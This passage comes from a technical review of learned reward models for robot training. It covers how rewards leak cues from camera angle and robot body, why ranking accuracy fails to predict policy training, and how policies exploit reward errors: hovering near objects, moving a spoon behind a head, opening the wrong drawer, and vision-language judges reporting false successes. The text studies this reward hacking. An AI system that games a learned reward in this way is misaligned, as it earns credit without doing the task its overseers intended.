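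On ManiSkill, a different set of simulated tasks, the experiments turned the view by up to 32° and compared DiTaR with ReWiND alone.

| Camera yaw | ReWiND's change divided by DiTaR's | Videos in which DiTaR changed less |
|---|---|---|
| 4° | 3.8 | 82% |
| 8° | 5.2 | 86% |
| 16° | 4.8 | 86% |
| 24° | 10.7 | 100% |
| 32° | 6.6 | 100% |

With a second ManiSkill camera, the overall change was 3.2% for DiTaR and 18.5% for ReWiND, but this varied between runs. In one run, where a robot pushed a T-shaped block into place, the change was 0.4% for DiTaR and 29.0% for ReWiND.

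These are direct measurements of leakage, and all four rewards leak. DiTaR leaks least in every comparison, but its change of over 24% on simulated runs is still substantial. The percentages are less comparable between methods than they seem, because they depend on where each reward has its zero. A rise from 0.2 to 0.3 is 50%, but if 1 were added to every reward, the same rise would be from 1.2 to 1.3, or about 8%. In episodes of fixed length, adding that constant would not change which policy is best.

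The training data also differed, since the three earlier rewards learned from expert videos of the simulated tasks, while DiTaR learned mostly from large collections of real robot videos with several kinds of robot and camera. Only 5% of DiTaR's data came from the two simulators. Its lower leakage could come partly from this variety, not only from the way it separates the task from the rest.

The tests do not measure exploitation, because every recording shows competent execution. They don't show how the rewards would score a gripper that stopped 30 cm short of its target but lined up with it in the camera's view. Turning or zooming the camera would not expose that mistake, because the gripper and target would stay on the same line of sight. The second camera could expose it, but only if the robot made the mistake in a recording.

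Separate experiments did train policies with DiTaR's reward. On 12 simulated tasks, average success was 94.3%, compared with 65.2% for ReWiND and 56.8% without a learned reward. But all of these policies also received a reward for actually completing the task, so finishing was rewarded even where the learned reward was wrong. The simulated robots also appeared in a small part of DiTaR's training data, so these experiments did not test the reward on new types of robot.

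## A held-out body in X-MAGICAL: accurate ranking, failed training

A reward can rank recorded runs fairly well and still be useless for training. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) found an example in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, where they trained policies for a body missing from the reward's training videos. One reward put 75% of pairs of runs in the right order, but a policy trained on it could not get a single block near the goal. Their networks are small compared with the reward models of 2026, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

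### The sweeping task and its four bodies

They used X-MAGICAL, the block-sweeping world in which Zakka and colleagues tested XIRL. The three blocks start in a row at random horizontal positions, and the agent starts somewhere below them. The true reward at each step is the fraction of blocks in the target zone.

The three sticks have two actions, turning and moving forwards or backwards. The gripper has these and a third, which opens and closes its arms. The bodies also take different routes. The long stick visits little of the arena, while the gripper covers much more of it.

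The reward is computed from an image of the whole arena, but the policy receives numerical values for the agent's position and orientation, each block's position, and each block's distances from the agent and the zone. The policy does not have to find the blocks in an image, so poor vision in the policy cannot explain a failure.

### Demonstrations that include failures

XIRL originally learned only from successful runs, but Mattson and colleagues point out that demonstrations rarely all succeed, especially when people provide them. To imitate imperfect demonstrations, they added random actions to policies trained on the true reward, which made them perform worse. They collected 600 runs per body, 200 for training and 400 for testing, divided evenly by the number of blocks delivered. If the groups run from zero blocks to three, about three quarters of the videos end with the task unfinished.

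They then learned rewards from the gripper, the long stick and the short stick, holding out the medium stick. They compared five ways of learning from the mixed videos:

- XIRL Mixed applies the original XIRL method to good and bad runs together.
- The goal classifier learns to tell images of the finished task from other frames, and its estimated probability is the reward.
- X-RLHF learns a reward from 5,000 comparisons between pairs of runs, which may show different bodies.
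- XTriplets learns an encoder from ranked sets of three runs, then rewards closeness to the goal.
- XIRL-Buckets sorts the runs into 18 groups of 32 by quality and applies XIRL's alignment only within each group.

A sixth reward, XIRL trained on 200 successful runs per body, served as a reference. A program, rather than people, ranked or sorted the runs using the true reward.

XIRL normally sets its goal by averaging the videos' last frames. Those frames would be unreliable here, so Mattson and colleagues supplied separate images of the finished task. XIRL Mixed also used these images, so its problem was in the encoder, not the choice of goal.

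### Ranking accuracy and training results

The ranking test used 400 recorded runs of the medium stick. Mattson and colleagues summed the learned reward over each run and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking under the true reward. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of runs ranked in the right order. Kendall's tau is based on how many more pairs are ordered correctly than incorrectly, and ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one.

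They also trained medium-stick policies on each reward for 250,000 steps, repeating the training five times, and measured the true reward.

| Reward | Kendall's tau | Pairwise accuracy | Policy on the medium stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful runs only | 0.78 | 84% | Delivered all three blocks quickly |
| X-RLHF | 0.80 | 85% | Good, but clearly behind XIRL on successful runs |
| Goal classifier | 0.61 | 76% | Poor |
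| XIRL Mixed | 0.61 | 75% | Could not get one block near the zone |
| XIRL-Buckets | 0.52 | 71% | Slightly behind X-RLHF |
| XTriplets | 0.44 | 67% | Poor |

The accuracy figures slightly understate how well the rewards ranked the runs. Without ties, an accuracy of 75% would correspond to a tau of 0.50, not 0.61. The gap suggests that the accuracy measure counted pairs with equal true rewards as errors, and that roughly 8% of pairs were tied in this way, probably because neither run delivered a block. XIRL Mixed would have ranked about 81% of the remaining pairs correctly.

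XIRL-Buckets ranked fewer pairs correctly than XIRL Mixed but trained a far better policy. The two rewards with the highest ranking accuracy trained good policies, but accuracy did not predict which of the others would work. One passage in the paper says the XTriplets policy performed as well as the goal classifier's, but another says it performed far better.

Even among the top methods, the reward that ranked more accurately did not train the better policy. X-RLHF's reward jumped when a block entered the zone but gave little guidance in between, and it hardly rewarded progress after the second block. Its policies learned to push in as many blocks as possible in a single sweep. XIRL trained on successful runs rewarded progress throughout the task, including when the agent turned back to fetch another block. Its policies outperformed even those trained on the true reward.

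*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a similar mismatch in language models, where a reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench2 test was negatively correlated with how much the trained model improved. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes one possible reason: an accurate reward model may give the current policy's outputs such similar scores that they provide little signal for training. This could also explain the goal classifier's poor result, since its reward was low and almost constant on a failed run.

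### How a failed run can end with a high reward

Mattson and colleagues think XIRL Mixed probably got its result because its alignment method made any ending look like success. XIRL's cycle-consistency loss relies on all videos passing through the same stages. When some videos show failed attempts, matching them with successful ones pushes the embeddings of their last frames towards those of the finished task. Mattson and colleagues plotted one failed run in which the learned reward still rose sharply.

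An invented example shows how the loss can cause this. Suppose a successful video has four frames showing zero, one, two and three delivered blocks, with embeddings of 0, 3, 6 and 9. In a failed four-frame video, no block moves. An encoder that tracked only the blocks would give every frame of the failed video an embedding of 0. Every frame of the successful video would then match 0 and lead back to frame 1, so the average loss would be (0 + 1 + 4 + 9)/4 = 3.5. If the encoder gave the failed video the same embeddings as the successful one, the loss would be almost zero. Training therefore penalises the encoder for giving the failed video embeddings that show no progress. XIRL-Buckets largely avoids this because it compares failed videos only with runs of similar quality.

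A reward with this fault can still rank most recordings correctly. Suppose it ranges from −1 to 0 per step. A successful run that climbs steadily over 100 steps totals about −50, while a failed run that stays at −1 for 90 steps and then jumps to −0.1 for the last 10 totals −91, so the reward ranks them correctly. But a policy that reached the same kind of ending after 10 steps and stayed there would total −19, more than the successful run, without moving a block.

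The encoder can separate late frames from early ones when no block has moved only if something else in the image has changed. The agent's position is an obvious candidate, since every run starts with the agent below the blocks. If the reward responds to position, it leaks a cue that the agent can control. Mattson and colleagues did not test this, which would have required moving the agent in an image while leaving the blocks in place. They also did not report whether the learned reward rose during policy training, so the result does not show that the agent exploited the reward.

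Some newer reward models learn directly from failures. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) trains a video-language model on labelled robot failures, with separate outputs for progress and final success. Nie and colleagues note that RoboReward also trains on successful demonstrations cut short, which should teach it that the end of a video is not always the end of the task. However, *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) found that Robometer's predictions stayed high even after a robot departed from a successful course.

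### Demonstration quality or the new body?

Mattson and colleagues attribute the failed training to the quality of the demonstrations rather than the change of body, and their ranking results support this explanation. XIRL Mixed ranked 72% of pairs correctly for the gripper, 77% for the long stick and 72% for the short stick, all of which appeared in its training videos. It ranked 75% correctly for the held-out medium stick, which is within the same range. XIRL also transferred well to the medium stick when it learned from successful runs of the same three bodies.

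The medium stick is a fairly easy body to transfer to, because its length lies between those of two training bodies and it has the same actions as both. Mattson and colleagues trained policies only for this body, so they did not check whether XIRL Mixed would also fail on a training body such as the short stick. Failure there would largely rule out the new body as the cause. The experiment shows a transferred reward failing on a new body, but it does not show that an embodiment cue caused the failure.

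### How training moves a policy away from the data

A ranking test measures a reward's errors on recorded runs, but training a robot on that reward changes which situations occur. The spinning arm from Tien and colleagues is one example. They found another in a simulated feeding task, where a robot has to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. The reward they learned from 52,326 comparisons ranked 97.6% of unseen pairs correctly.

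In most of the recorded runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so its signed position relative to the mouth (positive in front, negative behind) fell as the robot did better. The learned reward favoured a lower signed position instead of a smaller distance. Moving the spoon from 10 cm in front of the mouth to 0 improves both measures, but moving it on to 10 cm behind increases the distance while the signed position keeps falling. The trained policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it.

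This policy scored 277.2 under the learned reward but −27.4 under the true reward, and it succeeded in 60.3% of attempts. A policy trained on the true reward scored 124.0 under the learned reward and 128.9 under the true reward, and it succeeded in 99.0% of attempts. The algorithm had found behaviour that scored more than twice as highly under the learned reward as competent feeding did, in a region that the recorded runs barely covered.

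Tien and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that is 0 when they are equivalent. A reward learned by a larger network was 0.210 from the true reward on the data used for reward learning, but 0.707 on the states reached in policy training. For a smaller network, the distances were 0.233 and 0.598. Someone comparing the two rewards only on the reward-learning data would therefore have chosen the larger network's, even though it was less accurate on the states reached in policy training.

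Tien and colleagues tried to remedy the failure by penalising the policy for leaving the recorded data. They used a discriminator to estimate how far the policy had strayed, but performance got even worse. The discriminator was another learned network, which gave the policy something else to exploit.

A similar shift probably contributed to XIRL Mixed's failure, and Mattson and colleagues cite this work when discussing the mismatch between ranking and training. However, Tien and colleagues showed directly that their learned reward preferred the bad policy, and there is no such measurement for XIRL Mixed. XIRL Mixed's ranking was also much less accurate, so it may have made many mistakes on familiar states too.

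### Successful transfer with RAPL

*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) had already reported successful transfer between X-MAGICAL bodies. Its method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), also inspired XTriplets. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is an extended version.

RAPL first trains an encoder on ranked sets of three videos. If video i is the best, j the middle one and k the worst, the encoder maximises

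P = exp(−d(i, j)) / (exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k)))

where d is the distance between two embedded videos. This brings the best and middle videos closer together than the best and worst. The X-MAGICAL experiments used 150 triplets, which a program ranked by the true reward.

The distance d comes from optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match the frames of one video with those of another. Every frame carries equal weight, and all the weight has to be matched. To train a policy, RAPL compares the robot's run with the closest of ten expert videos and gives frame t the reward

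rₜ = −Σₖ c(t, k) μ(t, k)

where c(t, k) is the cost of matching the robot's frame t with the expert's frame k, and μ(t, k) is the weight that the cheapest matching assigns to that pair.

This reward makes it harder for a robot to score well by reaching a final pose and staying there. In another invented example, an expert video has embeddings of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the cost is the difference between two embeddings. If the reward were based on distance to the goal, a robot whose frames all have an embedding of 9 would get the highest possible reward at every step. Under optimal transport, it would also have to match the expert's earlier frames, at an average cost of (9 + 6 + 3 + 0)/4 = 4.5. A robot that went through all four stages would have a cost of zero. However, the same rule can make the reward leak the expert's tempo. A robot that finished the task sooner, with embeddings of 0, 6, 9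 and 9, would have an average cost of 1.5.

The two tasks differed from the usual sweeping task. In the avoidance task, the agent had to push a block to the goal without entering a forbidden area. In the grouping task, it had to push two blocks together instead of one at a time. The encoder learned only from the short stick, and the reward then trained a gripper on avoidance and a medium stick on grouping.

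Both policies succeeded about as often as policies trained on the true reward. On grouping, the medium stick succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for the short stick when it trained on RAPL's reward. The medium stick is better suited to keeping the blocks together, so a reward that tracked the blocks should allow this improvement.

RAPL also transferred between two simulated robot arms, from a Franka to a Kuka. Its rank correlation with the true reward over time fell from 0.59 on the Franka to 0.47 on the Kuka, but the Kuka's policy still succeeded about as often as one trained on the true reward. By contrast, XIRL Mixed ranked runs of the new body about as well as runs of the old ones but failed in training.

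The arm experiments also contain a hint of an embodiment cue. Tian and colleagues mapped which parts of the image most influenced each network. A reward learned directly from 150 preference queries relied heavily on the robot arm and the background, and with 300 queries it still relied heavily on the arm. RAPL's encoder relied more on the objects, the point of contact and the goal. These maps make leakage plausible in the reward learned directly from preferences, but they do not measure how much that reward's output would change if only the arm changed.

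RAPL's advantage over an XIRL-style reward is weak evidence about transfer, because the XIRL-style reward had no information about forbidden areas or grouping. When Tian and colleagues removed the grouping preference and trained on the short stick, the two rewards led to similar final success rates.

### Why XTriplets did worse

Too little feedback is unlikely to explain XTriplets' poor result. It trained on 4,000 batches of 32 triplets, or 128,000 in all, though many must have reused the same 600 videos. Mattson and colleagues suggest that either the mixed-quality data or their choice of distance caused the problem. Data quality alone does not convincingly explain it, because RAPL's triplets also came from videos that ranged from bad to good.

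The choice of distance is a more plausible explanation. XTriplets replaced optimal transport with Euclidean distance, which does not search for the best match between frames. It also used XIRL's distance to a goal as the reward for policy training, so the policy no longer had to match a whole expert run. Mattson and colleagues' formula also measures the distance to the worst video from the middle one instead of from the best one, though this may be a misprint.

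The training videos also differed. RAPL's encoder learned from one body at a time, so differences between its videos came from behaviour and block positions. XTriplets had to compare three bodies and learn to ignore their shapes. Its accuracy ranged from 55% on the short stick to 75% on the long stick, which suggests it did not treat all bodies alike. Training both methods on the same mixed videos, with each distance and each kind of reward, would separate these explanations.

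## Large video-language reward models on unfamiliar robots

Mattson and colleagues trained their rewards on three simulated bodies, while RoboReward, Robometer and SOLE-R1, three reward models from 2026, were trained on many kinds of robot. This variety should make a reward less dependent on the look of any one gripper. It reduces dependence on arm pose less, because pose still predicts success on every robot unless the training data also show arms that reached their final pose without moving the object.

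All three start from Qwen3-VL, an openly available model that takes images and text as input and generates text in response. They differ mainly in where their examples of failure come from.

### How RoboReward turns successes into failures

For *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) took most of their videos from Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. All the demonstrations they used were successful, so they made failure examples from them in two ways.

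Relabelling pairs a video with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf" and none for "clean the pot on the stove". Clipping ends the video early but leaves the instruction unchanged. Lee and colleagues also added real failures from RoboArena, where people score robot policies, but these all come from one platform, DROID, which uses a Franka arm. The finished model takes a video of a whole attempt and grades the final state from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met).

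Relabelling helps reduce leakage because the same gripper appears with both high and low grades. But with both relabelling and clipping, the arm's pose still goes with the object's state. A clipped video of a drawer being opened ends before the arm has drawn back and before the drawer is open, while a relabelled one changes only the text and still ends with both in their final positions. The training data includes an arm in its final pose beside a closed drawer only if a robot really failed that way.

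Lee and colleagues also trained a smaller version of the model without the artificial failures. Its average error on their benchmark was 1.450 grades, against 0.845 when the same model was trained on all the data. On RoboArena the two were about equal, at 0.797 and 0.806. Lee and colleagues conclude that failures from a single platform cover too little. The robot's body may also have misled the model directly, since every failure in the reduced training set showed a Franka arm and the other arms appeared only in successes. However, the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the artificial failures, because many of the benchmark's failures came from the same relabelling and clipping.

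### RoboReward's accuracy on different robots

The benchmark has 2,831 attempts, and a person checked every grade. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, had an average error of 0.665, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, 0.811 for GPT-5 and 0.851 for Gemini 3 Pro. If all five grades were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2.

These results don't cover robots left out of training. Lee and colleagues split the training and test data by task description, and every robot dataset in the test also contributed to training. Even so, RoboReward's error ranged from 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place videos to 1.394 on videos of two arms handling a towel. The number of training examples for each arm doesn't explain this range. Franka arms supplied about half of the training examples, yet the error was 1.200 on one set of Franka videos and 0.493 on videos of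 a Cobotta arm, which had only 97 training examples. The tasks and scenes also differed, so the effect of the robot's body is unknown.

Lee and colleagues then used the reward to train a real WidowX arm, which also appeared in the training data, on two new tasks. Each policy started from the same weak base policy. The table gives success over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
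|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Three mistakes help explain the poor results of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google DeepMind's vision-language model for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a video in which the gripper misses the drawer handle, drops to the right of it, and leaves the drawer closed. It gave only 2 to an attempt that did open the drawer. It also gave 5 to a video that ends with the monkey hanging above the towel.

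When Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe the first video, it listed the objects correctly, then reported that the fingers closed around the handle and the arm dragged the box back. They suggest that the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. If so, an arm that merely approaches a handle could earn the reward for opening the drawer.

In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate rewards trained better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Neither Alakuijala and colleagues nor Mattson and colleagues had found a reliable link. Lee and colleagues had an easier case because they compared versions of a single model on a familiar robot and their policies had already learned from demonstrations.

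### Robometer and comparisons between attempts

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, wanted to use failed attempts that nobody had graded. It is hard to say whether a failed attempt to open a drawer was 30% or 50% complete, but easy to say that a successful one was better. They collected just over a million videos, covering 21 robot bodies and human hands, and trained the model on an instruction and two videos at a time. Training minimises the sum

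L = L_progress + L_success + L_preference.

The first term trains the model to predict t/T for each frame of an expert video. The second trains it to recognise when the task is complete. The third trains it to pick the better of two videos, with a loss of −log q, where q is the probability the model assigns to the correct choice. The loss is 0.11 for a confident correct answer (q = 0.9) and 2.3 for a confident wrong one (q = 0.1).

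Some pairs show a better and a worse attempt at the same task, some show two different tasks with an instruction that fits only one, and some show an expert video beside a version that runs partly backwards. The model receives eight frames of each video, so it cannot use length to choose between them. It also cannot use the gripper's appearance when one video is a rewound copy of the other. But rewinding moves the arm and the object back together, so it has the same limitation as clipping.

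Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested how much each part contributes, using their own recordings that were not in the training data. Kendall's tau measures how well the final rewards rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts.

| Training | Correlation with elapsed time | Kendall's tau | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
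| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ranking improved greatly, but the correlation with elapsed time on successful videos hardly changed, so testing these models only on successes would have made them look equally good.

Failed robot videos matter even more when a reward starts from human video, because collections of human video rarely include failed attempts, as Yang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Adapt2Reward* (2024). They adapted a video-language model using robot videos of a few tasks in a single environment. They grouped the failed attempts by similarity and trained a separate text prompt for each group, so the model could learn to recognise several ways of failing.

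### Robometer on new bodies

Robometer's outside test covers six robot bodies, three of them absent from its training data. Judging by the paper's lists, the new ones are a pair of Koch arms, a Trossen robot and an SO-101 arm. The paper reports 976 recordings in one place and 571 in another. RoboReward's best tau on this test was 0.50, compared with Robometer's 0.64. These averages combine new and familiar bodies, and the scenes and camera angles were also new, so the results are evidence of broad robustness but do not isolate the effect of the body.

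Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also used the reward to train policies for the SO-101 from a fixed set of good and bad recordings. On average, these policies succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative reward. The reward transferred successfully to a held-out embodiment, but this experiment, like PROGRESSOR's with a UR5 arm, is a weak test for exploitation.

When a Franka arm, which is familiar to both models, practised with their rewards, its success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues optimise policies against both models on a drawer task.

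### Training from random actions with SOLE-R1

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, set their reward model a harder test. The robot starts with a random policy and learns without demonstrations, a success signal or any true reward. At each step, SOLE-R1 receives the first image, recent images and its own previous estimate. It writes a short explanation of what has changed, then gives a progress estimate p between −100 and 100. The reward is

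r = ψ · clip(p, −c, c)

where ψ is a scaling constant and the clip keeps p within a range. The reward is the estimate itself, not the change in it, so a robot can keep earning reward by staying in any state that the model overrates. No completion reward corrects the error, unlike in the experiments with HOLD and DiTaR.

The progress training used about 41,000 videos. Schroeder and colleagues labeled progress in the real videos by elapsed time and reversed some segments. In simulation, they interrupted expert runs with random actions, which produced both genuine failures and recoveries. They spread the failures evenly over the stages of a task, from never reaching a drawer to opening it only partway.

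The simulated labels combine two distances:

y = (1 − β) · d_gripper + β · d_object

where d_gripper is the gripper's distance from the points where it should touch the object, d_object is the object's distance from its goal, and β sets the balance. Progress is then (y_max − y)/(y_max − y_min), using the largest and smallest values of y. Suppose that β is 0.5, the gripper starts 40 cm from the handle and the drawer has 20 cm to travel. At the start, y is 30. When the gripper reaches the handle, y is 10, and when the drawer is open it is 0. Reaching the handle therefore earns a label of 67% before the drawer has moved. This gives a random policy some guidance, but it also trains the reward to respond to the arm.

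### Results on 40 tasks

Schroeder and colleagues tested SOLE-R1 on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot. Robots trained with its reward succeeded at least 50% of the time on 24 tasks, compared with 7 tasks using GPT-5's reward and 5 using Gemini's. An attempt counted as a success if it met the goal at any moment. Each simulated result is an average of three training runs, while each real-robot result comes from a single run.

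Robometer, RoboReward and other specialised reward models had almost no success outside Meta-World, a simulator with a Sawyer arm, where some of them exceeded 40% success on four tasks. Robometer's training data included a few Meta-World videos. These results look much worse than the earlier ones on real arms, probably because the policies in those earlier experiments began with some competence. A random policy produces far stranger images, and the reward model has to distinguish slightly useful movements from useless ones.

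The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini was not quite equal. SOLE-R1 received images from a wrist camera and an external camera, while the general models received only the external view. Schroeder and colleagues chose this setup because the general models did worse with wrist images in preliminary tests. But a single view makes depth harder to judge, which could explain some of the false successes.

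OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so the counts of 7 and 5 do not show what general models can do now. But newer models are not always better judges. On RoboReward's benchmark, GPT-5.2 had an average error of 0.887, worse than GPT-5's 0.811.

### Perceived and true success

To find out why policies failed, Schroeder and colleagues plotted perceived success against true success for each task. Perceived success is the highest progress the reward model predicts during an attempt, averaged over the trained policy's attempts. True success is the highest true reward, averaged in the same way.

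If a robot hovers beside a closed drawer and the model predicts 90% progress, perceived success is high but true success is low. Schroeder and colleagues call this reward hacking. If the robot flails and the model predicts 5%, both are low. They call this failure signal-limited, because the reward is correctly low but gives the robot too little guidance to improve. Most failures with GPT-5 and Gemini were reward hacking, while most with SOLE-R1 were signal-limited.

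The plot is good evidence that the general models' rewards were too high for the final policies, but it doesn't show how the policies came to earn them. A model that overrated everything would also give high scores to a random policy, so the policies could have scored highly without learning to exploit the model's errors. Taking the highest prediction also means that one frame scored too high counts as much as an attempt scored too high throughout.

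*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) tracks both predicted reward and actual success throughout training on one task. A simulated Sawyer arm had to fit a nut onto a peg, and an unmodified Qwen3-VL model judged whether it had succeeded. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often detected success too early, for instance while the robot was still picking up the nut. The robot clearly exploited the reward, although that reward came from a general model rather than from videos of other bodies doing the task.

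RoboReward also failed to train a useful policy on this task and three others in Meta-World. Its training data included a real Sawyer arm, so an unfamiliar body probably doesn't fully explain the failures.

Gumbsch and colleagues reduced the false successes by rewriting the instruction. A second model proposes new wordings, and the method keeps a wording if it raises

TNR + 0.01 · TPR

on a few demonstrations. TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge correctly rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts. The small weight on TPR makes avoiding false successes the priority. On a task of moving a can, false successes fell from 26.1% of unfinished clips to none, while the share of real successes that the model recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%. These figures come from the same demonstrations that guided the rewriting, but policies trained with the new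 instructions did do better.

This remedy may not transfer to another robot. One rewritten instruction described a blue stick as red, apparently because of how the stick looked when the gripper lined up with it. That wording suits one gripper and one camera. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the method could overfit if visual conditions change.

### Partial credit for being close

Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and classified each by its main error. Three types of error occurred with every model: missing a brief event such as a button press, uncertainty about an object's state when the view was incomplete, and giving partial credit because the gripper was near the object or lined up with it. The table adds a fourth type, in which the model reported success despite clear evidence against it.

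| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Unclear object state | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Credit for being near or aligned | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that did not happen | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The third type is closest to the arm-pose problem, because the robot can bring its gripper to a handle without pulling. It was only slightly less common with SOLE-R1 than with the general models. SOLE-R1 differed more from them on the fourth type. Its partial credit usually stopped at a moderate level, which limits the reward for hovering but can still keep a robot hovering. Some of this credit is expected because the simulated labels reward the gripper for approaching the object.

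An ablation gives better evidence that training on genuine failures helps prevent exploitation. Schroeder and colleagues retrained SOLE-R1 without those failures but kept the expert videos with reversed segments. When they repeated the robot training, reward hacking increased substantially. Robots learned to hover near objects, match poses or hide the failure from view while the model predicted high progress. The reversed videos had taught the model that progress can fall, but not that an arm can reach the right place without moving the object.

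Removing the general training on spatial relations and changes between images also increased reward hacking. Removing the written reasoning mostly made the reward flatter and noisier instead. The results for genuine failures fit Robometer's ablation and go further, because Schroeder and colleagues trained policies and compared predicted success with true success.

### Does SOLE-R1 ignore the gripper?

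Schroeder and colleagues list several robots that learned tasks with SOLE-R1's reward, although the model had not seen their bodies in training: the Sawyer arm in Meta-World, the WidowX AI arm and the Fetch mobile robot in the simulator ManiSkill, and a real Franka arm with different gripper fingers and a different wrist camera angle. Robots also solved tasks filmed from new external views. The WidowX AI is a less convincing case than the others, because the training data contain many videos of an older WidowX arm. One of the 40 tasks used an SO-100 arm, which is not on the list of successes.

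They conclude that the reward is "not narrowly tied to a particular kinematic chain or gripper appearance" and instead tracks changes in the objects. The results support only the weaker claim that the reward was good enough to train those robots on those tasks. A robot can learn from a reward that is affected by its gripper's appearance if the effect shifts every estimate equally, and a reward that tracks the arm's motion can still work on tasks like HOLD's Close Drawer.

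The failures are just as hard to interpret. The robot usually changed together with the simulator, the objects and the camera, so any of these changes could explain a low success rate on a new arm. The design of these models doesn't guarantee that they ignore the robot's appearance either. Lee and colleagues, for instance, left RoboReward's image encoder unchanged during training, and Kim and colleagues found that features from another frozen encoder were sensitive to changes in a robot's appearance.

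Measuring leakage would require a controlled comparison, and ManiSkill would be a convenient place to run one because Schroeder and colleagues already used it for the same cube-lifting task with a Franka, a WidowX AI and an SO-100. A researcher could fix the positions of the cube and the fingertips, render the scene with each gripper in turn, and compare SOLE-R1's estimates. They could also render the same scenes from several cameras to measure leakage from the viewpoint, as the DiTaR experiments did for other rewards. Including scenes where the gripper is at the cube but has not lifted it would show whether a new gripper changes the partial credit for being close, which a policy could exploit.

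## Predicting what a policy will exploit: the drawer and stacking experiments

In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but it also became more likely to open the upper drawer instead. The false cue is a wrong object, not the robot's body or the camera, and the reward model was already familiar with the Franka arm used in the hardware tests. The experiments are still relevant to embodiment cues because they show, on robots, how an error in a learned reward grows during training and how to predict that growth before training starts.

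### Opening the wrong drawer

The simulated cabinet starts with its upper drawer partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt is a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. The remaining attempts are other failures, most of which make little progress. These labels come from the simulator's state, which the reward model never receives.

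The policy was a diffusion policy, a network that produces movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. After learning from demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, using either a learned reward or the true opening of the middle drawer. The table shows the change in each rate, in percentage points, measured over 512 test attempts per policy.

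| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both rates rose in all five training runs with Robometer's success estimate. With true completion, the change in wrong-object failures was too small to distinguish from zero. The published recipe adds progress estimates and ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

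The policy exploited the reward even though its success rate also rose. Before training, Robometer gave an average reward of 0.64 to successes, 0.61 to wrong-object failures and about 0.18 to other failures. Replacing one of these other failures with a wrong-object failure therefore raised the reward almost as much as replacing it with a success. At those averages, the extra wrong-object failures contributed about as much to the rise in learned reward as the extra successes.

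Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment from a second starting policy and compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts that had first failed in ways other than wrong-object failure, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Training mostly turned low-scoring failures into successes or wrong-object failures, both of which score highly, so the success rate alone did not reveal the new wrong-object failures. The second policy is a less clean test because its earlier training had already used learned rewards.

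The effect also appeared on a real Franka arm with a cabinet built to match the simulated one. Three policies per reward ran 40 trials each, without further training.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures between the two rewards has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points, so its direction is well supported but its size is uncertain.

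### Why the reward model looked accurate

A common measure of a reward model's accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the first starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. Counting only wrong-object failures, it was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

The overall figure is a weighted average:

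A_all = λ · A_wrong + (1 − λ) · A_other

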